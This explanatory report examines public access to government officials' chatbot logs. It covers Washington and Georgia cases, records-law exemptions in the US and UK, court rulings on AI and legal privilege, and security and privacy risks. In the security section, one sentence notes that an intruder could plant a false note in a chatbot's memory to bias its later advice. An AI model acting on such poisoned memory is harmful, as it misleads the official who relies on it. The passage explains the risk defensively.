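The state officials who read the Lummi letter and the companies that bid for the software contract could not tell that ChatGPT had written part of what they were reading. Washington's state IT department had tried to prevent this in 2023 with interim guidelines for state employees, which call for a label on all AI-generated content used in government business. The label should give the model, the exact prompt and the name of the person who reviewed the output. With such a label on the Lummi letter, the Department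 of Commerce would have known much of what Sanford learned only by requesting records.

None of the records Sanford reviewed had a label. The cities may not all have broken a rule, because the guidelines address state employees and Bellingham was still writing its own policy. The evidence against Everett is stronger, because its IT department told staff in mid-2024 to label AI-generated material released to outside audiences for policy decisions. In spring 2025 Franklin sent her unlabelled letter asking a member of Congress to co-sponsor the drone bill. She told Sanford that people would probably want to know when a government uses AI, but could not remember whether her staff had told her that ChatGPT wrote the letter.

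Lund doubted that labels would ultimately be necessary. "AI is becoming everywhere all the time," she said. Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, argued that employees who review a chatbot's text before sending it take responsibility for it, so they do not need to disclose where it came from.

Burdick's argument settles who is to blame for a mistake, but recipients may also care how much thought went into the reply. Bre Garcia, the resident who had complained about the snow, found the city's reply dismissive even before she knew how staff had written it. When the reporters showed her the log, she wondered whether anybody had seriously thought about what she wrote. A label on the reply might have hurt her just as much, but it would have let her ask for an answer from a person.

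Lund has a better point about labels that show only that a writer used AI. If nearly every document passes through a chatbot, such a label doesn't distinguish a letter whose grammar a chatbot corrected from one it wrote from three sentences. The state's label would, because it includes the prompt, but it works best for short exchanges. Bellingham's staff consulted ChatGPT about the AI policy for more than a year, and no label could hold all of those prompts. For work like that, a label could list the model, the reviewer and the location of the city's log.

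Everett planned to recommend citing AI when it does "more than mere language refinement", while Bellingham had not decided whether to require any disclosure. Seattle's 2023 policy requires attribution when a final product makes substantial use of AI-generated text.

### Similar investigations in 2026

Reporters elsewhere began to copy the Washington requests. Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees' AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide* mentions journalists in Chattanooga, Tennessee, who obtained many chatbot records and found that their city had also used AI to write its AI policy. Researchers at Stanford University plan to file hundreds of requests with state, federal and foreign governments and collect the logs in one place. The council of Snohomish County, whose seat is Everett, responded to the original stories by organising an assembly of about 40 residents to write an AI policy.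 A city in California received a request for its "generative AI records", according to CSDA.

The Stanford collection could give a better idea of how common each use is, but only if enough governments comply. Some, such as the Pennsylvania governor's office, have already refused, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld a refusal by Louisville. If cautious governments refuse, the collection will show only how employees of more relaxed ones use chatbots, however many requests the researchers send.

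In the autumn of 2026, Steven Hsieh sent over 120 local governments more than 150 requests for chatbot conversations involved in writing laws (*Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, Transformer, 2026). Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few conversations. Only Lee Spell, city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), supplied his entire history. It contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, nearly two a day, all from a free ChatGPT account.

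On 23 December 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT to rewrite another Georgia county's proposed data centre rules for Kingsland. The city council passed the result 3–0 in March. Before the vote, one member praised the work, saying, "I don't know who put it together". Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) notes that the ordinance allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, which Kingsland does not have. Because Spell pasted in the other county's text, a reader of the full log should be able to check whether the phrase came from there or from ChatGPT.

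The council had held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell learned of this in April at a meeting with a local environmental group, and later that day he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law" while working on a follow-up email. He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

Spell's prompt resembles the one in Bellingham but is weaker evidence. The Bellingham employee stated an aim before the city published its requirements, so that prompt helps explain why they include a particular clause. Spell wrote his a month after the council voted. It shows that he worried about how the missing hearing would look, but it is no evidence that he knew about the problem at the time of the vote.

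Kingsland had also admitted part of the problem long before Hsieh published the logs. In May the city announced that it was considering a 90-day suspension of the ordinance, and questioned in a public notice whether it should have taken further steps before adopting it, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). Spell apologised in the same notice. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026). The logs revealed that the ordinance had been drafted with ChatGPT, which at least one council member who voted for it had not known.

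The logs also show how little Spell sometimes contributed. For an ordinance on preventing contaminated water from flowing back into the public supply, ChatGPT offered to write the full text, a schedule of fees and a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time. Two weeks later, the city approved the package almost unchanged, including a $25 annual registration fee that the water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. Staff in the Everett logs often argued with the chatbot when it made a mistake, but the superintendent, who knew the correct fee, was not part of Spell's conversation. Spell's one-word replies also don't show whether Spell had read the draft.

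## When governments may withhold the logs to protect candor

Lee Spell handed over his entire ChatGPT history, but Louisville, Kentucky, refused to release any chatbot conversations from its mayor's staff. Other American governments have refused similar requests. Their usual reason is that officials need to think in private before they decide. Lawmakers wrote this idea into many access laws long before chatbots existed.

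### The argument for secrecy

The argument has four steps:

1. Officials make better decisions if they can first explore unpopular and half-formed ideas frankly.
2. A conversation with a chatbot is exploration of this kind.
3. If outsiders could read the conversations, officials would stop having them or would hide them.
4. That loss would outweigh what the public gains from reading them.

Few people dispute that officials need room to explore ideas. Suppose a health minister asks a chatbot what would happen if she closed a third of the country's small hospitals, learns that ambulance journeys would be dangerously long, and drops the idea. A newspaper that obtained the chat could truthfully report that she had considered the closures. If she expected such a report, she might never ask, and might later approve a smaller round of closures without knowing the danger. *"Preliminary" by Policy?*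 (Brummett, 2026) describes the same worry in Kentucky law, where lawyers argue that releasing early thoughts could stifle contrary opinions and undermine confidence in the final decision.

Privacy can also keep mistakes from being caught. Kingsland's water superintendent could have corrected the fee in the backflow ordinance if shown ChatGPT's draft. Officials can show drafts to colleagues without releasing them to the public, so the need for frank exploration is a reason to withhold the logs from the public for a while, but not from everyone.

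A chatbot is only partly comparable to a human adviser, because disclosure can inhibit the person who types the prompts but not the chatbot. A civil servant who writes a blunt memo risks offending the minister or looking partisan to the next government. A chatbot has no career, and publishing one of its answers won't make the next one blander. The person typing may still have a lot to lose, since a question like Kristersson's "should we think the complete opposite?" is easy to mock.

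Many conversations also contain no exploration of ideas. Everett's staff asked a chatbot for a finished letter about the drone bill, and the Bellingham employee who wanted a requirement to exclude Origin already favoured another company. Access laws commonly require staff to release the parts of a record that no exemption covers. A records officer might object that nobody can separate real deliberation from other requests in thousands of pages, so the law should protect everything, but Peter Kyle's department managed to separate his official exchanges from his private ones.

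The public can gain a lot from seeing the logs. Raw Story reported that Kingsland's data centre ordinance let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. Spell had therefore used a chatbot to draft a law that gave discretion to his own office. The ordinance doesn't show where the waiver came from, but a reader of the log can look for it in the other county's rules, ChatGPT's text and Spell's prompts. Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?*, makes the broader point that residents can see almost nothing of how their leaders use AI to write rules that bind them.

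The argument for secrecy depends on how much is lost when officials are afraid to ask questions. Its defenders can rightly point out that scandals make news while nobody notices an unasked question, but this also makes the loss hard to measure.

### Whether disclosure changes what officials write

Britain's Freedom of Information Act came into force in 2005, and critics soon complained of a "chilling effect", meaning that officials wrote less, or less honestly, because outsiders might read what they wrote. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London studied the Act's effect on central government for a 2010 book and found little evidence of chilling. The House of Commons Justice Committee heard senior figures describe the effect when it reviewed the Act in 2012, but could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had a chilling effect.

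Neither inquiry could rule it out, because both relied heavily on what officials said about themselves, and researchers cannot count documents that officials avoided writing.

The US Federal Reserve provides better evidence of how disclosure affects candor. Its interest-rate committee had recorded its meetings for years, but most members did not know that the staff kept transcripts. The transcripts' existence became public in late 1993, and the committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said once they knew it would be published.

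Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members became less willing to voice dissent. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse the language of the meetings in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. They found that the newer members conformed more but also prepared more thoroughly, and a measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more.

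A chat log is more like those transcripts than like a memo because it records every word. An official who expected publication might therefore ask more careful questions but be less willing to test an unpopular idea. The comparison is imperfect because committee members were also performing for each other, while an official using a chatbot has no audience.

The Washington logs contain some frank prompts, but they are weak evidence that disclosure does no harm to candor, because the Bellingham employee probably did not expect a reporter to read the prompts. A fairer test would compare chats from the same offices before and after the stories of August 2025, but nobody appears to have done this. Mayor Lund's new habit of logging in suggests openness, but she described it to the reporters who had asked for the logs.

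Officials can hide a chatbot conversation more easily than a memo, because they only need a personal phone or a temporary chat. That makes some evasion likely, but it is a poor reason to exempt the logs, because an exemption would reward officials for threatening to break the rules. If officials instead stopped using chatbots for sensitive questions and went back to asking civil servants, the loss might be small, and critics such as Virginia Dignum would consider it a gain.

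### The American deliberative process privilege

American law protects candor through the deliberative process privilege, which covers advice and discussion before a government decision. Exemption 5 of the federal Freedom of Information Act applies this privilege to requests for records. The exemption covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an agency could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit.

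To use the deliberative process privilege, an agency must show that the record is internal to the government, predates the decision it concerns, and was part of weighing what to do. The privilege generally does not cover facts that staff can separate from the advice. Since 2016, the agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm the interest the exemption protects. In Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that agencies must explain concretely how release would cause that harm, and that general warnings about chilled discussion are not enough.

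The privilege continues after the agency makes its decision. A rejected draft stays protected, but advice loses protection if the agency expressly adopts it as the reason for its decision. The privilege expires 25 years after the record was created.

These tests don't require two people to take part. Agencies have withheld officials' own notes and unsent drafts under the same exemption, so an official's prompts can probably qualify. The chatbot's outputs are harder to classify because publishing them would not make its later answers more guarded. An agency could argue that an output reveals what the official asked, and therefore what the official was considering. That argument works for a page on the consequences of closing small hospitals, but it is weak for an explanation of quantum physics.

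Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, asked the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting office, for the prompts and responses they had used in writing official policies. Both refused, and HUD cited the deliberative process privilege, according to Steve Zansberg's article for the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition. If the group sued, HUD would have to explain what harm it foresaw from releasing the conversations. In other cases the administration has argued that the federal Act does not apply to DOGE. That dispute is about what kind of body DOGE is, so its outcome would settle little about chatbots.

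### Consultant, notebook or reference book

Lawyers can compare a chatbot to a paid consultant, a private notebook or a reference book, and each comparison leads to a different answer about whether the government may withhold the logs.

American courts have often treated a consultant's report as internal to an agency, because the consultant does work that an employee might otherwise do. The Supreme Court considered the limits of this idea in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), which concerned documents that Native American tribes had sent the department about water allocation. The Court did not decide whether consultants' reports generally count as internal, but held that the tribes' documents did not, because the tribes were seeking water for themselves.

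The company that trains a chatbot has commercial interests, even if the chatbot has no interests of its own in that sense. For example, ChatGPT's answer to Kyle about small businesses included ideas for public support, and OpenAI, which sells AI to businesses, would probably benefit from such support. Nothing shows that this interest shaped the answer, but a requester could cite that interest to argue that the output came from an outside party with a stake in the policy.

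Zansberg treats the chatbot as something like a consultant and likens disclosing what lies behind its answers to naming the people who contribute to public policy. That comparison supports disclosing that a chatbot took part, but it is weaker support for releasing the conversation, because an agency can often name its advisers and still withhold their advice. His stronger point is that the government bears the burden of proving that an exemption applies.

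The comparison of chatbot logs to a notebook favours secrecy most. The Kentucky Attorney General quoted an older opinion that likened officials' notes to yellow pads full of outlines and "doodlings". FedScoop reported that, under National Archives guidance, a chatbot conversation that an official uses only for "personal convenience" may not be a federal record. But the comparison suits the official's prompts much better than the chatbot's outputs, because a chatbot, unlike a notebook, can supply a fee or a legal clause that the official had not thought of.

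If a chatbot is like a reference book, its outputs deserve little protection, because officials will be no less frank if the public can read a definition of digital inclusion, one of the things Kyle looked up. The sensitive part is that an official looked it up, which makes the chat resemble a browsing history. A dispute over Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro's browsing history shows how little a requester may gain from winning such a case. On 27 March 2026 the state's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals from refused requests, ordered the governor's office to produce the history or describe an actual search for it. The governor's office replied that, according to his chief of staff, Shapiro had confirmed that he never browses the internet on state devices. Todd Shepherd, a reporter, challenged that reply. His Bucks Independence article, *Shapiro’s office doubles down*, reports that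 the records office said it could not review compliance with its own order and that this was a matter for a court.

One conversation can fit all three comparisons. A minister might ask what a hospital catchment area is, type out her worries about closures, and then ask which hospitals to close. If an agency withheld the whole conversation as a notebook, it would also be withholding a definition and outside advice.

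### The British exemptions

What a chatbot resembles matters less under British law. The exemption in section 35 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information held by a government department that relates to the formulation or development of government policy. The department does not have to show that release would do harm, and it does not matter who or what produced the text. If the health minister's chat about hospital closures relates to a policy, the exemption covers both the prompts and the outputs.

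Section 36 covers information that section 35 does not, and local councils can use it too. It applies if a "qualified person" reasonably believes that release would be likely to inhibit "the free and frank provision of advice" or "the free and frank exchange of views for the purposes of deliberation". In a government department that person is a minister, so ministers could give the opinion on their own chats. Hamish Hansford, an Australian official, was in a similar position when he signed the decision on his Copilot logs.

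An exchange with a chatbot may not count as an exchange of views. A department would have a stronger case if it argued that releasing the logs would make officials less frank when they ask for advice. No tribunal appears to have considered the point.

Under either exemption, the authority may withhold the information only if the public interest in keeping it secret outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Officials usually argue that they need a "safe space" to finish the policy without interruption. This argument is strong while the minister is still deciding and weak afterwards. Officials usually also argue that release would have a chilling effect on future discussions. In a 2019 case involving the Cabinet Office, the Upper Tribunal noted that earlier rulings treated claims of a chilling effect with caution.

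The timing of a request can therefore decide its outcome. If the minister consulted the chatbot in March and announced her policy in June, her department would have a good case for refusing a request in April but a much weaker one if the same request came in September. Once the government has made a decision, section 35 also stops covering statistics that officials used as background. If the chatbot supplied the figures on ambulance journeys and the department relied on them, the public could probably obtain them.

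### Pennsylvania

The most important American ruling so far came from Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records in February 2026. The public broadcaster WITF had asked more than two dozen state agencies for their employees' ChatGPT logs. Governor Shapiro's office refused, claiming the chats were both "notes and working papers" for an employee's personal use and "internal, predecisional deliberations". The records office largely sided with the governor, WPSU reported.

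A chat in which an employee thinks through a housing policy can meet both grounds, although one describes a private note and the other a contribution to the state's decision. Pennsylvania's courts have removed most of the conflict by reading "personal" to cover papers that are personal to an official in carrying out public duties, and to exclude papers about the official's private life. The official must also not have distributed the papers outside the office, according to the tests summarised in the Pennsylvania Office of Open Records' *Todd Shepherd and Broad and Liberty v. Pennsylvania Office of the Governor*.

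An agency has to prove that an exemption applies, but a sworn statement can be enough. The records office should accept the statement as true unless there is evidence of bad faith. This puts a requester at a disadvantage, because only the agency has read the chats. For example, a chatbot's answer is no longer just a personal note once an employee pastes it into a letter and sends it, but the requester would need the chat to prove that this happened.

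The state's AI policy makes it even easier to withhold the logs, because it allows employees to use generative AI only to draft material that a person then reviews. If employees follow the policy, the governor's office can describe nearly every chat as research or early drafting, as it did when it refused WITF's request. The number of people affected is growing, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* puts it at more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies.

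Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's newspaper association, said the ruling does not exempt every chat. She considers each one "presumptively public" until an agency proves otherwise, and said that a policy or press release written with AI is public too. But the finished policy would not show what the chatbot contributed. The exemptions for notes and drafts are among those that Pennsylvania agencies cite most often, and Melewsky told WPSU that agencies often use them vaguely.

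The governor's office did release one chat, about housing. No appeal against the ruling appears to be public. In April 2026, the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, a state appeals court, upheld another agency's partial refusal in *Terry Mutchler v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission* (2026), a case about predecisional deliberations that did not involve AI.

Requesters may be able to obtain data about a chat even when its text is withheld. In the case about the governor's interviews, Shepherd also asked for data about the recordings, such as their dates and lengths. The governor's office called the recordings a modern equivalent of handwritten notes and said the data served no official purpose. The records office ruled that the exemption for notes did not cover the data. By the same reasoning, a requester might obtain the date and length of each chat, which would show whether an official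 consulted a chatbot in the days before a decision.

### Kentucky

Louisville refused a request on similar grounds. In September 2025 Josh Wood asked for all the ChatGPT histories of the mayor's office since the start of that year. The city called them notes and preliminary drafts, and the Kentucky Attorney General agreed on 19 November.

Wood argued that typing into ChatGPT is like talking to an outside company, so the exemption for frank discussion among public employees should not apply. The Attorney General answered that the chats record the use of a software tool and include no communications with anyone outside the city. On this view, prompts are like the notes an employee makes when starting a draft.

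The decision treats the outputs differently. Louisville's policy requires a person to review everything a chatbot produces, so the Attorney General reasoned that an output is always a preliminary draft. It remains exempt even after the city has acted, because writing a second draft does not "adopt" the first. A footnote adds that an output could be a final record in a city without such a policy.

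Brummett finds the decision legally sound and suggests that other agencies can benefit from it by forbidding employees to copy and paste answers, defining AI use as help with drafting, and training staff accordingly. In a footnote, Brummett reminds agencies that Kentucky law forbids them to subvert the Open Records Act by obstructing access.

The reasoning is persuasive for prompts but weaker for outputs, because a review policy doesn't show whether employees actually reviewed them. If someone in Louisville accepted a chatbot's text as readily as Spell did in Kingsland, the output would still count as a "preliminary" draft because of the policy. To challenge this using the footnote, a requester would have to show that nobody had reviewed the text, and the best evidence of that would be in the withheld log.

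Withholding the logs also protects little when a letter goes out exactly as the chatbot wrote it, because the public can already read every word and secrecy hides only where the words came from. Wood had 30 days to appeal in court, and no appeal appears to have become public. Under Kentucky law, an Attorney General's decision has the force of law between the parties if nobody appeals it in time.

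### Colorado Springs and states that released chats

Zansberg reports that Colorado Springs cited two exemptions when it refused to give a local television station the mayor's chatbot conversations. One covers "work product assembled for the benefit of elected officials". Colorado law defines this as advisory or deliberative material from within or between agencies that someone communicates to help an elected official make a decision. That definition fits a briefing that an aide prepares with a chatbot and sends to the mayor. It fits less well if the mayor typed the prompts, because then no staff member assembled or communicated anything.

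The city also cited the deliberative process privilege. In Colorado, this privilege protects only material so candid or personal that releasing it would probably stifle frank discussion within the government. If the requester asks for a sworn statement, the city must provide one that describes each document and explains why releasing it would cause substantial injury to the public interest. A blanket refusal to release a mayor's chat history would be hard to defend under that rule.

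Other states have been more open. The Texas Department of Transportation released many ChatGPT conversations in 2025, according to Zansberg. North Carolina's Supreme Court refused in 1992 to add a deliberative process exemption to the state's public records law. The UNC School of Government advises that the state's governments may withhold AI records only on the grounds that state or federal law provides for any other record. Both states have continued to make policy, but nobody has compared how frankly their officials write with how frankly Kentucky's do.

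### What court rulings on legal privilege mean for government lawyers

Government lawyers have separate protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to seek or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Courts began to apply both to chatbots in 2026.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant used Anthropic's Claude to analyse his legal position and later shared the results with his lawyers. The government seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, according to National Law Review's *Questions to AI Models May Be Discoverable* (2026). Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data, and the defendant had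 acted on his own initiative.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, Rakoff wrote that legal privileges depend on a "trusting human relationship", which nobody has with an AI tool. The deliberative process privilege instead protects the way a government reaches decisions, and a private note can be part of that even though its author confided in nobody. If this privilege also required a trusting human relationship, agencies might have trouble using it for chats.

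For a city attorney, the main danger is pasting a confidential memo into a free chatbot. Boardman Clark's *AI and Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) warns Wisconsin municipalities that a court may treat this as voluntarily giving the memo to a third party, which can end the privilege. The city could then also have little basis for withholding the memo from a journalist. The law firm advises officials to treat public AI tools as third parties.

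Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Judge Holds Generative AI Communications Are Not Privileged* (2026) describes the ruling as narrow, because it concerned a non-lawyer who used AI without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff suggested that a chatbot might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed its use. A government lawyer who uses a workplace tool under a contract that guarantees confidentiality has a much stronger claim to privilege than Heppner had.

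Another federal court was more protective in *Warner*, holding that using ChatGPT did not in itself waive work-product protection because AI programs "are tools, not persons", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Claims for AI Generated Chat Materials*. The litigant in *Warner* was representing herself, which Hinckley Allen's *When Your AI Tool Becomes a Witness* describes as an important difference from *Heppner*. Roth and Wexler (2026) note in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that legal commentators are divided over how far privilege should extend.

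Governments may have trouble relying on both rulings. Louisville won because the Attorney General regarded ChatGPT as a tool, while *Heppner* treats a public chatbot more like a third party who has heard a confidential conversation. If a city calls its chatbot a tool when a journalist requests the logs, an opponent in court will probably cite *Heppner* against it.

### Releasing logs later or in part

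Besides releasing a log at once or withholding it forever, a government could release it after a fixed delay, release only the outputs, or release it once the decision is final. The table applies each rule to the Bellingham software contract and to the invented minister who considered closing hospitals.

| Rule | Bellingham contract | Hospital closures |
|---|---|---|
| Release after 25 years | The prompts from March 2025 become public in 2050 | The minister has probably retired by then |
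| Release outputs only | Readers get the requirements without the instructions to favour one company | The answers reveal what she asked |
| Release once the decision is final | The prompts become public after the mayor approves the contract in June 2025 | The idea stays private until she announces a different plan |

A long delay protects candor best. Federal law limits the deliberative process privilege to 25 years, and Britain's exemptions for policy and frank advice generally lapse after 20. Such delays suit historians but are far too long for a company that lost a contract or a resident who wants to challenge an ordinance. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that even a five-year delay does not stop disclosure from affecting what people say.

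Releasing only the outputs does little to protect an honest minister. It withholds the minister's own words, but the outputs often repeat or imply the question, so they reveal much of what the minister wanted to keep private. They can also mislead readers who cannot see what the minister asked for. In Bellingham, the prompts were the evidence of wrongdoing, so an outputs-only rule would have hidden the most important part of the log.

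Release after the decision is the best of the three. It protects officials while they are still choosing, when publicity can do most harm, and lets the public see the log while courts and voters can still act on it. Washington State already has a version of this rule. It exempts drafts, notes and recommendations to protect frank discussion before a decision, but its Supreme Court has held that the exemption ends once the agency implements the policy. Kentucky keeps drafts exempt permanently, without clear evidence that officials need the longer protection.

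The rule needs some exceptions. A minister may drop the hospital plan in June and revive it in October, and a negotiating position can remain sensitive after the first agreement. Some decisions are never made, so an official could keep a log secret by leaving the matter open. A government could set a deadline, perhaps two years after the last prompt, for either releasing the log or explaining why the matter is still open.

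Any of these rules fails if the log is destroyed before its release. The American archives' rule for intermediary records, for example, could let an agency delete a chat just before it was due to be released. A government that delays a log's release would also have to preserve the log until then.

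## Security and privacy risks of the logs

A chat log that a government preserves for later release is a target for theft. An official may also tell the chatbot's provider something the company should never have learned, even if nobody else sees it. A court may later order the company to hand over the stored log. The government may also lawfully release prompts that seem harmless but let a careful reader work out a secret.

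The chatbot provider's copy of a log and the careless release of a log are separate risks with different remedies, though people often discuss them as one. Banning public chatbots does not make a careless release safer, and redacting a released log does not remove anything from the provider's copy.

### Telling the provider a secret

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reportedly uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The uploads triggered several automated security warnings, according to a Politico story summarised in MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*. The documents were not classified. CISA said Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use, although its parent department prohibited the tool for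 most employees. He last used it in mid-July, according to the agency's statement in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*.

Permission to use the tool evidently did not settle what was safe to upload. Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala for copies of every document he had uploaded and for the department's internal review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

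OpenAI can read chats when it has a reason to, although uploading documents does not publish them and quite possibly nobody at the company read these. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. One draft mentioned 300 operators in the user's province alone. Others described over 100 tactics, and one described operators posing as American immigration officials.

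In October 2025 the user also asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI banned the account and published much of what it had learned. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of this kind, told reporters that the operation had "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

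OpenAI was looking for abuse, and a minister who asks about podcasts would probably never attract its attention. But the case shows how much a provider can learn from one employee who uses a chatbot to improve their writing. The employee may not have thought of this as disclosing the reports.

### What a stolen log would give a foreign service

In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* that a leak at the AI platform 302.ai had exposed private chats and business documents. It is unclear whether any of the chats belonged to officials. OpenAI has said that criminal groups and state-sponsored intelligence services try to get into its systems.

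An intelligence service could use a leader's chatbot log to help predict what the leader will do. The CIA has long built profiles of foreign leaders for this purpose, using public information and material collected by spies. It has also developed a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers, according to a New York Times article republished as The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The article gives no evidence of how accurately these virtual leaders predict the behaviour of the real ones. Their accuracy presumably depends on the material used to build them, and speeches are poor material because leaders write them for an audience.

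A chat log could reveal a leader's plans before they are announced, as the hypothetical health minister's questions about closing hospitals would. It could also reveal a leader's doubts about particular policies. Kristersson told a newspaper that he asks chatbots whether to "think the complete opposite", but only his log would show which policies he asked this about.

Logs can also show an opponent what an official doesn't know. If a trade minister asks a chatbot to explain "rules of origin" the night before a negotiation, and the other side sees the log, it learns that the minister depends on advisers for that subject. It may then wait until the advisers are out of the room to make its hardest demand on it. By contrast, nobody gained much from learning that Peter Kyle had asked twice what digital inclusion was.

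The log might also show how to persuade the leader, because it records which answers the leader accepted, argued with or regenerated. If a prime minister rejects most answers that open with an economic forecast but accepts most that open with a historical parallel, a foreign ambassador would do well to begin with history. The ambassador's government could also use the log to have its own chatbot imitate the prime minister, and rehearse arguments against it. Nobody has publicly shown that this works.

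A thief might be able to profile an official from the chatbot's memory alone, without reading the whole log. In November 2026 Russia's interior ministry warned that the information in a chatbot's memory can amount to a digital dossier on the user (Kommersant, *В МВД предупредили о рисках для данных при использовании ChatGPT*, 2026). Someone who broke into the account could also add a false note to that memory and so bias the chatbot's later advice to the official.

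A stolen chat log is more useful than stolen email for predicting one official's next step, because people ask a chatbot things they would not yet raise with a colleague. It is also easier to misread, because it contains no replies from colleagues that would show why the official asked. Stolen email is more useful for learning what a government has agreed and who is loyal to whom. The emails that Russian military intelligence stole in 2016 from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, included colleagues' advice and extracts from her paid speeches.

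### Harmless prompts that reveal a secret

Questions that seem harmless individually can reveal a secret when released together. Suppose a foreign ministry receives a request for its minister's chats from April and releases four questions. The minister asked when the sun sets in a certain foreign port in mid-May, how many passengers a car ferry can carry, whether a nearby island requires yellow fever certificates, and how to tell staff politely that they may bring only one bag. Together, these questions suggest that the ministry is about to evacuate an embassy by sea, but a records officer who checks them one at a time will find nothing secret.

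Such clues add up quickly. Suppose a reader of the logs initially puts the chance of an evacuation at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. If a minister who is planning an evacuation is five times as likely to ask each question as one who isn't, each question multiplies the odds by five. After one question the chance is still only about 5 percent, but after four the odds are 625 to 99, or about 86 percent. This calculation treats the questions as independent clues. The figure should be lower if another explanation, such as a family holiday, could account for several of them at once.

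OpenAI's investigators made similar connections in the Chinese case. One prompt mentioned a website called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and they found the same phrase in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation two years earlier. They matched a private log to public posts, but anyone reading a released log could do the same with an unusual project name.

American lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on a secret programme. The theory is easy to abuse because almost any fact might reveal something when combined with another, so an agency could cite it to refuse every request. A fairer method is to review the release as a whole and consider what it would reveal at that date. Once the embassy staff are home, the four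 questions reveal little. Removing the times would also help, but it would make the log weaker evidence about a decision.

### Who holds copies

The same conversation can exist in the official's account, on the provider's servers, in the employer's compliance store and on the computer of the records officer who exported it to answer a request. Deleting one copy leaves the others. An American court can also stop a provider from deleting its copy, as happened in 2025 in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and other publishers.

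The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) ordered the company to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

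The effect on an official depended on the type of account (OpenAI, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, 2025).

| ChatGPT product | Normal deletion | Covered by the order |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus and Pro | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Yes |
| Team | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Yes |
| Enterprise and Edu | The employer sets the period, and deleted chats go within 30 days | No |
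| Direct connection for software developers (API) | OpenAI's logs go after 30 days | Yes |
| The same connection with a zero-retention agreement | OpenAI stores nothing | No |

The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could see the stored data.

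Gottumukkala's last known use of ChatGPT was while the order was in force. If he was using an ordinary consumer account, deleting his chats that July would not have removed them from OpenAI's systems. The European exception depends on where the user was when typing. If a Swedish minister used a personal account while visiting Washington that June and then deleted the chat, OpenAI may still have a copy. The order was also worded broadly enough to cover temporary chats, so an American company could have held a record of an official's conversation for a lawsuit while the official's employer had none.

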